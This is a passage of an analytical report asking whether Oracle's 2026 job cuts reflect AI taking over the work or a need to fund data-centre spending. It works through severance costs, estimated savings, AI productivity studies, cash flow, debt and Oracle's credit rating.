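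At $86,000 per job, the $299 million left to record would cover about 3,500 more job cuts. Oracle may have used some of that amount from June to August 2026, when it recorded $94 million of restructuring and other expenses, compared with $415 million a year earlier (Oracle, 2026). If all $94 million belonged to the 2026 plan, about $205 million remained, enough for roughly 2,400 job cuts. Cutting many more jobs than that would probably require Oracle to enlarge the plan again or adopt a new one. Five days after Oracle released those results, Hale (2026) reported another round of layoffs in *Oracle lays off undisclosed number of employees in restructuring, but hiring continues*.

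### How much the cuts save each year

The best-known estimate of the saving is from TD Cowen, which said in January 2026, before the main round of cuts, that cutting 20,000 to 30,000 jobs could free $8 billion to $10 billion. Capacity (2026), a trade publication, and the business magazine Entrepreneur describe this as free cash flow, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, while Stocktwits' *Oracle Layoffs Hit Nearly 20% Of Workforce Despite Surging Revenue* describes it as a reduction of up to $10 billion in annual expenses.

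The estimate is hard to believe as a yearly saving. It implies that each job costs Oracle $400,000 a year at the lower end of the range (20,000 jobs and $8 billion) and $333,000 at the upper end (30,000 jobs and $10 billion). Oracle spent $10,272 million on research and development in fiscal 2026, including stock awards and computer equipment. That is about $221,000 for each of the roughly 46,500 people who worked there, based on the average of the two year-end headcounts. The same calculation for services gives about $125,000. A yearly saving of $10 billion from cutting at most 30,000 jobs across the company would almost equal Oracle's entire research and development expense.

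TD Cowen's figure is even harder to accept as free cash flow. Stock awards count as an expense but use no cash when Oracle grants them, and higher profits normally mean higher taxes, so cutting a dollar of expenses usually adds less than a dollar to free cash flow. The figure would fit normal employment costs if it covered about two years, and it would also be easier to accept if it included savings other than pay, such as offices and outside contractors.

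A simpler estimate multiplies the 21,000 jobs by an assumed cost per employee. At $150,000 to $200,000 each for salary, bonus, stock, benefits and payroll taxes, the saving would be $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion a year, or 15% to 20% of Oracle's operating income in fiscal 2026. This range is only an illustration, and Oracle has published nothing that confirms it. The assumed cost is reasonable because it lies between the averages for services and for research and development. But it may be too high, since more than half of the lost jobs were outside the United States, many of them probably in countries with lower pay. At $100,000 per job, the saving would be $2.1 billion a year.

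### How long the cuts take to pay for themselves

The payback period is the one-off cost divided by the yearly saving:

| Assumption | Yearly saving | Months to recover $1,804 million |
|---|---|---|
| 21,000 jobs at $100,000 | $2.1 billion | 10 |
| 21,000 jobs at $150,000 | $3.2 billion | 7 |
| 21,000 jobs at $200,000 | $4.2 billion | 5 |
| TD Cowen's lower figure, taken as yearly | $8 billion | 3 |
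| TD Cowen's upper figure, taken as yearly | $10 billion | 2 |

On any of these assumptions, the cuts pay for themselves within a year. Most large layoffs recover their cost quickly, because severance costs weeks or months of pay, while the saving continues for as long as the post stays empty. The payback period would be just as short whether AI had taken over the work or Oracle had stopped doing it, so it is little help in explaining why Oracle made the cuts.

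The calculation also counts savings from people who resigned as part of the plan's savings, although Oracle paid them no severance. If Oracle laid off 15,000 people and the other 6,000 resigned, the layoffs alone would save $2.3 billion to $3.0 billion a year, at $150,000 to $200,000 per person, and would pay for themselves in seven to ten months.

Oracle kept employees with 60 days' notice on normal pay until the end of May, so their departure saved almost nothing in fiscal 2026.

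A larger uncertainty is how much of the saving Oracle spent on its cloud business. Oracle gives no amounts for the investments in "resources and geographies" that offset some of it. If "resources" includes new employees, the net fall of 21,000 accounts for their number but not their pay. For example, if Oracle laid off 26,000 people who cost $175,000 each and hired 5,000 AI specialists at $300,000 each, headcount would still fall by 21,000, but the yearly saving would be about $3.1 billion instead of $3.7 billion. If Oracle meant equipment or buildings, the saving on pay would be unaffected, but Oracle would have spent it on something else.

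The first results after the cuts suggest a smaller net saving than the illustrative range. Oracle reported that its combined expenses for services, sales and marketing, research and development, and administration were $389 million lower in June to August 2026 than a year earlier. That is about $1.6 billion a year, and at that rate the plan would pay for itself in about 14 months. The comparison leaves out the staff who run Oracle's cloud, because Oracle reports their pay together with the cost of its data centres. It also reflects pay rises, new hires and the cuts Oracle had already made by August 2025.

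## The case that AI took over the work

Oracle will keep saving on pay only if it can manage without the people who left. Supporters of the substitution explanation think it can, because AI tools now write code, maintain databases and answer routine questions that employees used to handle. They think Oracle would have cut many of the jobs even if it had not been building data centres. The best evidence comes from Oracle's executives, who told investors three weeks before the emails of 31 March that AI was letting them run smaller engineering teams.

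### What the executives told investors

In slides that Oracle (2025) prepared for financial analysts, dated 16 October, co-founder and chief technology officer Larry Ellison said that most of the company's new application programs were AI-generated code. He also claimed a tenfold gain in productivity from a new AI language for APEX, Oracle's tool for building business applications with little hand-written code.

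Ellison's slides included no measurement to support the tenfold figure. It can't hold for research and development as a whole unless output there also grew many times over. If output had stayed constant, Oracle would have needed only about 5,000 people there instead of 50,000, but it still employed 43,000 in May 2026. The figure may be true of the forms and reports people typically build with APEX.

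Oracle made the case most clearly on 10 March 2026, when it released its results for the quarter to February. Oracle (2026) wrote that it had "been restructuring" its product development teams into smaller groups because code-generating models had become so efficient, and that the technology let it "build more software in less time with fewer people". Gizmodo reported that Mike Sicilia, one of Oracle's two chief executives, told analysts on a call that day that AI coding tools were enabling "smaller engineering teams" to deliver more complete products more quickly. According to CRN's *Oracle Q3 Earnings*, one of his examples was a new website generator, which Oracle had used to build its own website.

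The timing makes these statements more credible. Before the largest round of layoffs, and before anyone had asked it to explain layoffs, Oracle said it was already moving to smaller teams. But investors had recently been selling shares in software companies, fearing that newcomers with AI could copy their products. Sicilia told them that AI coding tools would be a threat "if we weren't adopting them", so he had a reason to stress how far Oracle had gone in adopting them.

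Oracle did not repeat the claim about fewer people when it announced its next results on 10 June. In June Oracle (2026) used the March passage's heading, "AI Market and Technology Evolution", for a passage on data centres, databases and medical software. It attributed the quarter's higher operating profit partly to "operating efficiency actions" and did not mention AI as the reason for them. Hilary Maxson, who had become finance chief two months earlier, used similar words on the call (*Oracle Q4 FY26 Earnings Call*, 2026). She expected efficiency actions to reduce operating costs slightly in fiscal 2027 as well.

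The other chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, did discuss coding in June, saying that agentic coding tools had "completely changed how Oracle operates". Oracle published the same words on its blog. (An agentic tool carries out a series of steps, such as editing files and running tests, whereas earlier tools mostly suggested the next few lines.) Magouyrk was arguing that demand for AI data centres would last, and drew no conclusion about the size of Oracle's teams. Ellison, who had made the boldest claims, did not speak on the call, according to CRN's *Oracle Q4 Earnings*.

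The change between March and June is weak evidence against the substitution explanation, because Oracle had just laid off thousands of people and may have preferred a blander phrase, and it named AI in its annual report twelve days later. By September, Maxson was speaking of "simplification and efficiency actions", and none of the executives on the call discussed the size of engineering teams, according to the transcript published by Stock Alarm. In October, Sicilia questioned whether all of today's work would be "necessary" in future (Hale, 2026, *Oracle co-CEO Mike Sicilia questions whether all of today's work will be 'necessary'*), but he was talking about future work, not the jobs Oracle had already cut.

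### How AI could remove a job

Sometimes a tool can do a person's whole job, and the company no longer needs anyone in the post. More often it does some of the tasks of everyone on a team, so fewer people can produce as much as before. Managers then have to decide whether to ask for more work or let people go. Oracle's executives made claims only about smaller teams, and none named a job that AI now does alone.

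A programmer normally receives a request, finds the relevant parts of a program, writes a change and tests it. A colleague reviews the change before the company releases it. An AI agent can take the written request, search the code, edit several files and run the tests, trying again if they fail. The programmer then spends more time describing what the change should do and checking the result.

Suppose writing and testing code take 40% of a ten-person team's time and an AI agent halves that. The team saves 20% of its hours and could do the same work with eight people. But each person has lost only a fifth of their tasks, so the manager has to redistribute the rest before anyone can leave. The saving shrinks if reviewing the agent's code takes longer than reviewing a colleague's.

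Oracle has an approach that might leave people with much less generated code to review. Magouyrk explained in September that agents can write a short, readable definition of an APEX application, while Oracle's existing software provides the security and runs the program. Small teams could then plausibly build new business applications, though the approach helps less with the old, complicated code inside Oracle's database.

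Database administrators back up data, install updates, add capacity and find out why a search has become slow. Much of this work follows a pattern in which software detects an unusual measurement, tests the likely causes, applies a known fix and checks whether the measurement returns to normal. Since 2018 Oracle has sold a database that does part of the work automatically. A language model can also read error messages and manuals, which helps with faults that nobody wrote a rule for. People are still needed for rare failures and for changes that could destroy data, but one specialist can supervise far more databases. AI comes closest to taking over a whole job in this area, although that is partly due to older automation.

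In customer support, a chatbot can answer common questions and pass the rest to a person with a summary. The number of cases it closes overstates the labour it saves, because it tends to take the easy ones. If it handles 40% of cases and those used to take half as long as the average, it saves 20% of the staff's time. AI can also help staff with the remaining cases. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied the gradual introduction of AI among 5,172 support agents at a software company and found that agents using it resolved 15% more problems per hour on average.

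Sales operations staff keep customer records, prepare quotes and look for likely buyers. One of Ellison's October slides showed how AI could do some of this. A user asks which customers will probably buy another product within six months, and the system emails those customers with suitable references from other customers. The slide promoted a product, so it is not evidence that Oracle's own sales department worked that way. Such a tool also needs some human supervision. Forrester's *What Oracle’s Layoffs Really Signal For B2B Marketing, Sales, And Revenue Operations* warns that some companies learn which decisions need human approval only after something breaks or after they have cut staff.

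AI may also reduce the work of installing Oracle's software for customers, which many of its consultants do. Sicilia said in September that the time needed for some complicated health-care installations had fallen from a high double-digit number of months to single months. For early NetSuite customers, he said, it had fallen from more than ten months to less than ten weeks. Shorter projects could mean fewer consultants, but they could also let the same consultants serve more customers. Sicilia also said Oracle was adding engineers who work directly with customers on AI.

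### Looking for cases inside Oracle

In the most specific case, AI agents reportedly took over the work of 47 database administrators in Austin, Texas, with three senior architects supervising. The Next Web credited the case to Time magazine in June and warned that it could not be verified from Oracle's disclosures. The article also said that Oracle had described replacing entire teams of administrators, but quoted no such description.

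The earliest traceable source for these numbers is the financial news site investingLive (2026), which published them on 12 March, before the mass emails, and attributed them to unnamed sources inside Oracle. Time's feature on the layoffs, for which it interviewed eight former employees, came out after the emails and does not mention the Austin team. The Next Web may have had another article in mind or credited the wrong publication.

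That account appears beside several claims that turned out to be wrong. investingLive described a cut of 20,000 to 30,000 jobs as publicly confirmed, but the figure was TD Cowen's estimate. It reported severance of up to 18 months' salary and faster delivery of promised stock, but American employees later said that severance was capped at 26 weeks' pay and that they lost their undelivered stock. It also reported that AI could handle roughly 94% of database problems before a person had to step in. Going from 47 administrators to three supervisors is also a 94% reduction. This may be a coincidence, or someone may have derived one number from the other.

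Nothing public confirms the case. Neither the annual report nor the results announcements of March and June mention it, and no member of the team has come forward by name. The lack of a layoff notice is weak evidence against it, because 44 job losses at one site would not on their own require one under federal law. The story is technically plausible because much of a database administrator's work follows set patterns. Even if true, it would account for only about 0.2% of the fall in headcount.

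The former employees who spoke to Time gave more direct but mixed evidence about the tools. A technical writer said that Oracle had asked her team to document its working methods to train AI systems, and then laid her off. That supports the view that AI took over the work, but she also said that the company's chatbots produced poor text and saved no time. A software manager said that junior engineers were producing faulty code with AI, which senior engineers then had to fix. A former Cerner employee found AI helpful, but after the September layoffs Oracle raised its expectations further, and she worked 60 to 80 hours a week.

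Eight laid-off employees are not a fair sample of the company, and they had little reason to praise its tools. But their accounts show that Oracle was pressing employees to use AI and, in some cases, to help train it to do their work. The accounts are much weaker evidence that AI was already doing that work well. If the Cerner employee's experience was common, the remaining staff made up for some of the lost labour by working longer hours.

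### What AI could do when Oracle decided on the cuts

Oracle planned and carried out the cuts between mid-2025 and spring 2026, while coding tools were improving quickly. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates how long a software task can be, in hours of skilled human work, before a model fails half the time. It estimated a little over two hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and more than ten hours, with a very wide margin of error, for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. These tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which a change to an old product often lacks. Even so, AI was a much better reason for cutting engineers in March 2026 than in August 2025. This fits the filings, in which Oracle added AI to its explanation of the restructuring plan only after the 2025 rounds.

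In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) measured productivity in ordinary jobs rather than performance on tests. They analysed experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. The companies gave a randomly chosen group access to GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. Developers with the tool completed about 26% more pull requests, the proposed changes that programmers submit for review. The margin of error runs from roughly 6% to 46%, and less experienced developers gained more. The experiments predate agentic tools, so they may understate what Oracle's engineers could gain by 2026. Pull requests also range from trivial to large, so the increase in useful software may differ from 26%.

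Experienced programmers working on code they know well may gain less from AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR tested this in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they had contributed to for years, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI on each task. With AI, the developers took 19% longer. They had expected to take 24% less time, and afterwards they still believed they had taken 20% less. The study is small, but its setting is closer than that of most studies to the upkeep of a mature product such as Oracle's database.

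METR began a larger version of the study in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. Ten developers from the original study now took 18% less time with AI, with a margin of error from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less time, with a margin from 15% less to 9% more. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the time saved, because many developers held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The tools had probably stopped slowing such developers down by early 2026, but the size of the gain was still unknown.

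Oracle's research and development staff fell by 14%, so each remaining person had to produce about 16% more to keep output constant. That increase is well within the range that Cui and colleagues found, and it was a reasonable hope for the tools of early 2026. AI could therefore account for the whole cut in that department, although some of its staff write little code.

The argument is weaker outside research and development, which lost about 7,000 people, a third of the total. Oracle's executives said nothing comparable about the other 14,000 jobs. Sales and marketing shrank by a larger percentage than research and development, though its staff don't write the products.

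Studies of individual programmers are also little help in judging whether AI can finish a job without one. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Remote Labor Index* by giving AI agents real freelance projects, in fields such as game development, architecture, data analysis and video, and having people judge whether the results were at least as good as a professional's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

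Oracle sent the March emails five months after the October result and more than seven months before the November one. It had no access to the model that scored 41.3%, so the November figure isn't evidence that AI could do the work of the people Oracle dismissed. The October figure suggests that agents could rarely complete a whole professional project when Oracle was planning the cuts. But the index doesn't measure partial help, and an agent that fails at 97% of complete projects might still save a team a fifth of its time. Many of the projects also involve design or video, which have little in common with maintaining a database.

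### More output or fewer people

A company whose engineers become more productive can keep them all and build more. The number of people it needs is its total output divided by the output of each person, so the effect on jobs depends on how much more it wants to produce. For a team that starts with 100 people, the arithmetic is:

| Gain in output per person | People needed for the same output | For 10% more output | For 25% more output |
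|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91 | 100 | 114 |
| 16% | 86 | 95 | 108 |
| 26% | 79 | 87 | 99 |
| 50% | 67 | 73 | 83 |

With a 26% gain, a company that wanted 25% more software would need almost as many people as before. Cheaper development may make more projects worth doing. In March Oracle said it was building applications for more industries at lower cost, which would use up some of the labour AI had saved.

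Supporters of the substitution explanation can reply that Oracle's older businesses are hardly growing. In fiscal 2026 its software revenue fell by 1% to $24.5 billion, while revenue from cloud applications rose by 11% to $15.9 billion. Together they grew by about 3%. If demand for new code grew at a similar rate, a 16% gain in output per person would leave Oracle with more engineers than it needed. But revenue is a crude measure of how much software a company has to build, and the comparison leaves out databases sold through the cloud, which Oracle counts as infrastructure and which grew by 29% in the last quarter. The reply is convincing for mature products but much less so for Oracle's expanding businesses.

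### Cutting before the gains arrived

Oracle may also have cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work later. *Oracle Plans Thousands of Job Cuts in Face of AI Cash Crunch* (Ford, 2026), Bloomberg's early March report on the plans, suggested this was a reason for some of the cuts. Such a forecast could easily be wrong. In METR's first experiment, developers misjudged their own speed even after finishing the tasks, so managers who relied on their engineers' impressions could have overestimated the gains too.

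Six months after the emails, Magouyrk told employees that AI was speeding up coding but that the gains were not reaching customers fast enough, according to Scott's *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Co-CEO Warns AI Coding Gains Are Not Reaching Customers* (2026). This weakens Oracle's March claim that it was building more software in less time, at least from the customers' point of view. It weakens the claim about fewer people less. If testing, security checks or installation were delaying products, Oracle could have lost programmers without delivering any later.

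The rise in the Remote Labor Index makes cutting jobs in expectation of better AI look less reckless in hindsight, since a manager who expected rapid improvement in March 2026 was right about the direction. But the people Oracle dismissed that spring lost their jobs before the improvement came, so someone else had to do their work in the meantime, unless Oracle dropped it. Ford also reported that the plan came during a cash shortage caused by spending on data centres. Expectations about AI could therefore have influenced which jobs Oracle cut, and the need for cash could have determined how many.

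## The case that the cuts help pay for data centres

Supporters of the funding explanation argue that Oracle had promised customers far more computing power than it could pay for from its own earnings, and that payroll was one of the few large costs it could cut quickly. This explanation doesn't depend on how good Oracle's AI tools were.

### Who made the argument, and when

TD Cowen made this case in January 2026, in the note that forecast 20,000 to 30,000 job cuts. Capacity reported the bank's estimate that Oracle's contract with OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, could require $156 billion of capital spending. TD Cowen suggested layoffs and a sale of the medical-records business Cerner to help finance this spending. The note deserves some weight because the bank expected large cuts two months before the layoff emails went out, and based that forecast on Oracle's need for money. But its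 estimate of the savings was probably more than double the true figure, so it also overstated how much layoffs could help.

In Bloomberg's report of 5 March, Ford presented the coming cuts as a way to manage cash during the data-centre expansion. Reuters repeated the phrase "cash crunch" in *Oracle plans thousands of job cuts as data center costs rise* (2026) and added that investors had grown worried about how Oracle would pay for the data centres it needed to serve OpenAI, Elon Musk's xAI and Meta.

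They had reason to worry, because Oracle had raised its capital spending forecast for fiscal 2026 from $35 billion to $50 billion in December 2025, and in February had announced plans to raise $45 billion to $50 billion from investors during the calendar year. According to The Week's *AI bill comes due* (2026), analysts expected Oracle's cash flow to stay negative until about 2030. The same article cites Bloomberg's finding that Oracle had just begun reviewing open posts in its cloud division, which in effect froze or slowed hiring there. A shortage of cash could explain a hiring freeze in the fastest-growing part of the company more easily than weak products could.

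On 10 March, Fortune (2026) put Oracle's free cash flow over the previous twelve months at minus $24.7 billion, compared with roughly zero three quarters earlier. Oracle's shares still rose nearly 10% in after-hours trading that day, so shareholders were not then punishing the company for its spending.

After the emails went out, commentators linked the cuts to data centre spending more firmly. The Next Web called the financial logic easy to follow and mentioned reports that several American banks had started charging more to lend for some Oracle data centres, or had stopped lending for them. The analyst firm Constellation Research wrote that Oracle was "clearly choosing GPUs over people". (GPUs are the chips that run most AI models.) But its next sentence left open whether AI had made Oracle more efficient, which is hard to reconcile with "clearly". Both inferred a motive from Oracle's finances,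 whereas Bloomberg had sources with some knowledge of the plan.

Both also overstated how much Oracle had raised by then, because they treated the full-year plan as complete. Since January, Oracle had sold $25 billion of notes (bonds) and $5 billion of preferred stock, but none of the $20 billion of ordinary shares that made up the rest. The correction supports the funding explanation, because Oracle still had to find buyers for those shares when it cut the jobs and so had more reason to show that it was controlling its costs.

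The timing of the first part of the restructuring plan also fits the funding explanation better than the idea that AI replaced the workers. Oracle budgeted $1.6 billion for job cuts in the summer of 2025, when AI coding agents were much weaker than by the following spring. By September it was forecasting $35 billion of capital expenditure, already two-thirds more than the year before. Free cash flow was still close to zero that summer, so under the funding explanation Oracle would have been cutting jobs before a cash shortage that it could foresee.

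### Where the money came from and where it went

Oracle spent $55.7 billion on capital projects in fiscal 2026, up from $21.2 billion the year before, and attributed the increase "primarily" to expanding its data centres. Operations brought in $32.0 billion, including $4.6 billion that customers had paid in advance under AI contracts. That left free cash flow at minus $23.7 billion, compared with minus $0.4 billion in fiscal 2025.

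| Cash in, fiscal 2026 | $ billion | Cash out, fiscal 2026 | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 32.0 | Capital expenditure | 55.7 |
| New notes | 42.7 | Dividends | 5.8 |
| New preferred stock | 5.0 | Scheduled debt repayments | 5.0 |
| Sales of investments | 4.9 | Other | 2.1 |
| Short-term financing of capital projects | 3.3 | | |
| Employee stock programmes | 1.3 | | |
| Total | 89.2 | Total | 68.6 |

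Oracle issued notes with a face value of $43.0 billion, and its total borrowings rose from $92.9 billion to $130.1 billion. The preferred stock pays a 6.5% dividend and converts into ordinary shares in January 2029. The interest rate on Oracle's new ten-year notes rose from 5.20% in September 2025 to 5.70% in February 2026, and the rate on its new forty-year notes rose from 6.10% to 6.85%. Changes in interest rates across the market may account for part of these increases.

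Several of these items suggest that Oracle was collecting cash wherever it could. It sold its stake in the chip designer Ampere. It spent only $95 million on share buybacks, down from $600 million in fiscal 2025 and $1.2 billion in fiscal 2024. On 6 March, the day after Bloomberg's report, it replaced a $6 billion credit line with a $10 billion one.

Other figures fit a cash shortage less well. Oracle ended the year with $31.9 billion in cash and securities, almost three times as much as it had at the start. It also raised its ordinary dividend from $1.70 to $2.00 a share, and dividends took $5.8 billion, more than the job cuts are likely to save in a year. The cash is the weaker evidence against a shortage, because Oracle needed it almost at once and spent $28.5 billion on capital projects in the next three months. The dividend is stronger evidence. Oracle could have reduced it without dismissing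 anyone but chose to save on payroll instead, and "shortage of cash" describes that choice only loosely.

On top of its borrowings, Oracle had committed itself by the end of May to $260 billion of leases that had not yet begun, nearly all of them for data centres. These leases run for fifteen to nineteen years, and Oracle expects them to start between the summer of 2026 and fiscal 2029. Spread evenly over their terms, they would cost about $14 billion to $17 billion a year, compared with the $3.0 billion that Oracle paid on its existing leases in fiscal 2026. After the fiscal year ended, Oracle signed a further $19 billion of purchase commitments for cloud equipment.

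Companies record rent on most leased data centres as a use of operating cash. Oracle lists pay, data-centre leases and power, taxes, and interest as the main uses of that cash. Payroll and data centres therefore draw on the same cash, even before counting what Oracle spends on chips.

### The contracts behind the spending

Lenders have financed all this because customers have already signed up for much of the capacity. Oracle reports these contracts as remaining performance obligations, meaning contracted revenue that it has not yet recognised. The total rose during fiscal 2026 from $138 billion to $638 billion, which is more than nine times the year's revenue. In September, Oracle (2026) put it at $664 billion.

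Oracle has not received this money, and most of it is not due yet. Oracle first has to lease or build the data centre, install the chips and connect the power, and then it earns the revenue over the years of the contract. Maxson expects about half of the total to become revenue within 36 months, according to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report by 龙 on the September earnings call. A large new contract can therefore worsen the cash shortage for a year or two before easing it.

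Oracle does not have to fund all of its data-centre hardware itself, because some AI customers pay for the chips in advance or buy and supply them. Oracle announced with its annual results that such arrangements covered $75 billion of hardware by June. The $30 billion of AI contracts it signed in the following quarter required no capital beyond its existing plans.

OpenAI accounts for almost half of the contracted revenue. Its contract is worth a reported $300 billion, which is 47% of the earlier $638 billion total and 45% of the later $664 billion total. *Oracle Is One Step From Junk* (Quirke, 2026) reports that the rating agency S&P put OpenAI's share of the earlier total at around half. The credit analyst Dubitsky (2026), in *AI Patient Zero*, put its share of the later total at about 45%. If OpenAI paid late or not at all, Oracle would still owe rent on buildings it had leased for up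 to nineteen years.

Oracle's managers reply that they could rent the capacity to someone else. In September, Magouyrk told analysts that customers had renewed or taken over expiring chip rentals at prices 20% above the old contracts. Most of those chips were at least four years old. This is good evidence that demand was strong in the summer of 2026. It is much weaker evidence that Oracle could replace OpenAI, a $300 billion customer, because OpenAI would be most likely to stop paying when other AI companies were cutting back too.

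Oracle expects to spend $90 billion to $95 billion on capital projects in fiscal 2027. Holloway (2026) says in *Oracle Q1 Results* that this forecast raises questions about financing. Oracle's own net outlay should be no more than $70 billion, presumably because customers will pay for some of the hardware. Free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in the first quarter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Oracle Q1 FY2027* (2026), and Oracle left the full-year forecast unchanged.

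Oracle extended the forecast at its investor day on 28 October. According to *甲骨文，大涨10%* (2026), from the Chinese financial news service 财联社, it expects capital expenditure to peak in fiscal 2027 and 2028, and free cash flow to turn positive in the second half of fiscal 2028 and reach at least $30 billion in fiscal 2029. Until then, apart from refinancing old loans, it plans to raise no more than another $20 billion, half from shares and half from debt. dpa-AFX's *Oracle Shares Gain On Long-term Outlook, Plans For Positive Free Cash Flow* (2026) links that day's jump in the share price to these plans. The plans depend on very fast growth. Oracle (2026) also set a revenue target of at least $225 billion for fiscal 2030, more than three times the figure for fiscal 2026.

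### How much the job cuts contribute

If the 21,000 jobs cost Oracle $3.2 billion to $4.2 billion a year, the illustrative range used earlier, the saving from cutting them is small compared with the cost of building the data centres.

| Compared with | $ billion | Yearly saving as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 | 55.7 | 6–8% |
| Shortfall in free cash flow, fiscal 2026 | 23.7 | 14–18% |
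| Planned capital expenditure, fiscal 2027 | 90–95 | 3–5% |
| Yearly rent on leases not yet begun | 14–17 | about 20–30% |
| Yearly interest and dividends on the notes and preferred stock issued in fiscal 2026 | 2.7 | about 120–150% |

Oracle spent about $150 million a day on capital projects in fiscal 2026, so a year's saving from the job cuts would have covered three or four weeks of that spending. At the rate planned for fiscal 2027, it would cover about two weeks. Even TD Cowen's figure of $8 billion to $10 billion is 5% or 6% of the $156 billion the bank thought the OpenAI contract would require.

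On 10 March, Oracle still expected capital expenditure of $50 billion for the year, but by 31 May it had spent $5.7 billion more than that. If managers dismissed thousands of people to close a budget gap, they also let that gap widen within three months by more than the dismissals would save in a year.

The cuts did little to help fund data centres in fiscal 2026, because Oracle was still paying for severance and notice periods. Customers' advance payments helped its cash position far more. The gap between gross and net capital spending planned for fiscal 2027 is at least $20 billion, roughly five times what the cuts save.

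These comparisons rule out the idea that the layoffs pay for the data centres, since investors and customers pay for most of them. Oracle may still have cut jobs so that it could afford the financing.

The last row of the table is the best support for that version. Oracle owes about $2.4 billion a year in interest on the notes it issued in fiscal 2026, plus $325 million in dividends on the preferred stock. The payroll saving would more than cover both. The first results after the cuts suggest a lower saving of $1.6 billion a year, which would cover a little over half the total but still be large enough to matter to a finance chief.

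### What lenders look at

The saving also recurs, so a single year's figure understates its effect. From fiscal 2027 through fiscal 2030, it would total $13 billion to $17 billion before tax. Oracle has promised to raise no more than $20 billion of additional money over those four years. Without the job cuts, it might have had to raise nearly twice as much from investors.

Lower payroll also raises profit, and lenders judge how much a company can safely borrow by comparing its profit with its debts. The $10 billion credit line that Oracle signed in March has a condition, called a covenant, that requires Oracle's earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA) to be at least three times its net interest expense at the end of every quarter. If Oracle broke the covenant, the banks could refuse to lend more and demand early repayment of anything it had drawn.

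Under the three-to-one rule, each extra dollar of yearly earnings allows 33 cents of extra yearly interest, enough to cover about $5.50 of debt at a 6% rate. The payroll saving would therefore support $18 billion to $23 billion of new borrowing, five or six times the saving, without lowering the ratio below three. This is how a saving of a few billion dollars can matter to a construction programme that costs far more.

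But Oracle was nowhere near breaking the covenant. Its net interest expense in fiscal 2026 was $3.8 billion ($4.6 billion of interest expense less $0.8 billion of interest income). Its operating income was $20.6 billion, 5.4 times as much, even before adding back depreciation and amortisation. The credit agreement has its own definitions, so the official ratio will differ somewhat, but adding back depreciation can only raise it. Oracle also hadn't borrowed anything under the credit line by the end of May. So although the covenant illustrates how lenders treat profit, it is a poor explanation of why Oracle needed to cut jobs in March.

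Pressure on profit margins is a more likely reason. Oracle makes less profit per dollar of sales from renting out chips than from its old software business. The newsletter Stock Market Nerd reported that gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, fell by five percentage points over the year because of infrastructure spending. It said tight control of other expenses had still raised the operating margin. The operating margin did rise in the last quarter, when adjusted operating profit grew by 22% and revenue by 21%, but over the full year profit grew slightly more slowly than revenue. As chip rental becomes a larger part of Oracle, managers have to keep cutting other costs, of which staff are a large part, to hold the overall margin steady.

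### The credit rating

Oracle's credit rating was a tighter limit than the covenant. Agencies such as S&P grade companies by how likely they are to repay their debts. Grades of BBB- and above count as investment grade, and anything lower is speculative, or "junk". Many funds are not allowed to hold junk bonds, so a company that falls below investment grade usually pays more to borrow and has fewer lenders. This would be a serious problem for Oracle, which needs tens of billions of dollars from investors.

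In June, Oracle's finance chief promised analysts "disciplined capital allocation" and listed preserving the company's investment-grade credit rating among her aims. In October, the company again named the rating as a priority, along with dividends and investment in growth. Neither statement mentions layoffs, but both show that managers had a financial target that lower payroll would help them meet.

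S&P cut Oracle's rating from BBB to BBB-, one step above junk, on 9 July 2026, with a stable outlook, as Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026) reported. The Chinese business site 财新网's *标普下调甲骨文长期发行人信用评级至BBB-* (2026) lists the agency's reasons as growing capital needs, an uncertain path to profit, a fast-changing and competitive industry, and heavy dependence on a few customers, but not payroll. Quirke adds that S&P admitted underestimating how much Oracle would have to invest. It now expected a cash deficit of about $42 billion in fiscal 2027, nearly double its earlier forecast.

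That revision alone was about five times the yearly saving from the job cuts. If Oracle cut jobs to protect its rating, the cuts were far too small to prevent this downgrade, though they may have helped keep Oracle from falling a step further. Among Oracle's main rivals, S&P rated Amazon seven steps higher, at AA, and Alphabet and Microsoft higher still, so a large saving on payroll would have mattered less to their lenders.

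Some critics think Oracle should already be rated junk. In the Fortune commentary *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) argued that S&P's figures pointed to a lower grade. Dubitsky thought the rating was six steps too high. He calculated that Oracle's debts and other commitments come to 9.3 times its earnings, compared with the three times he thinks an investment-grade company should have. Oracle uses a narrower measure and promises a ratio below 3.5 from fiscal 2029.

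Investors, like the critics, grew more worried about Oracle's debt. Stanciuc (2026), in *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade*, reported in July that Oracle's bonds traded at prices closer to those of junk debt. By October, investors were buying credit default swaps, a form of insurance that pays out if a borrower defaults, on several companies with large AI debts, including Oracle and the data-centre company CoreWeave (DiMauro, 2026, *The cost of insuring against AI company defaults spikes*). Dubitsky put the price for Oracle at around 300 basis points on 12 November, up from under 60 a year earlier. At that price, insuring $10 million of Oracle's debt costs about $300,000 a year.

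Most of this evidence comes from after the layoffs, so it can't show what Oracle's managers were reacting to in March. By then they could see that Oracle's borrowing costs had risen between September and February, that banks were reported to be reluctant to lend, and that free cash flow had fallen by more than $24 billion in nine months. They had reason to fear a downgrade, and it is reasonable to think this fear affected the size of the cuts, though no public document from Oracle confirms it.

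### Cuts "because of AI" without AI doing the work

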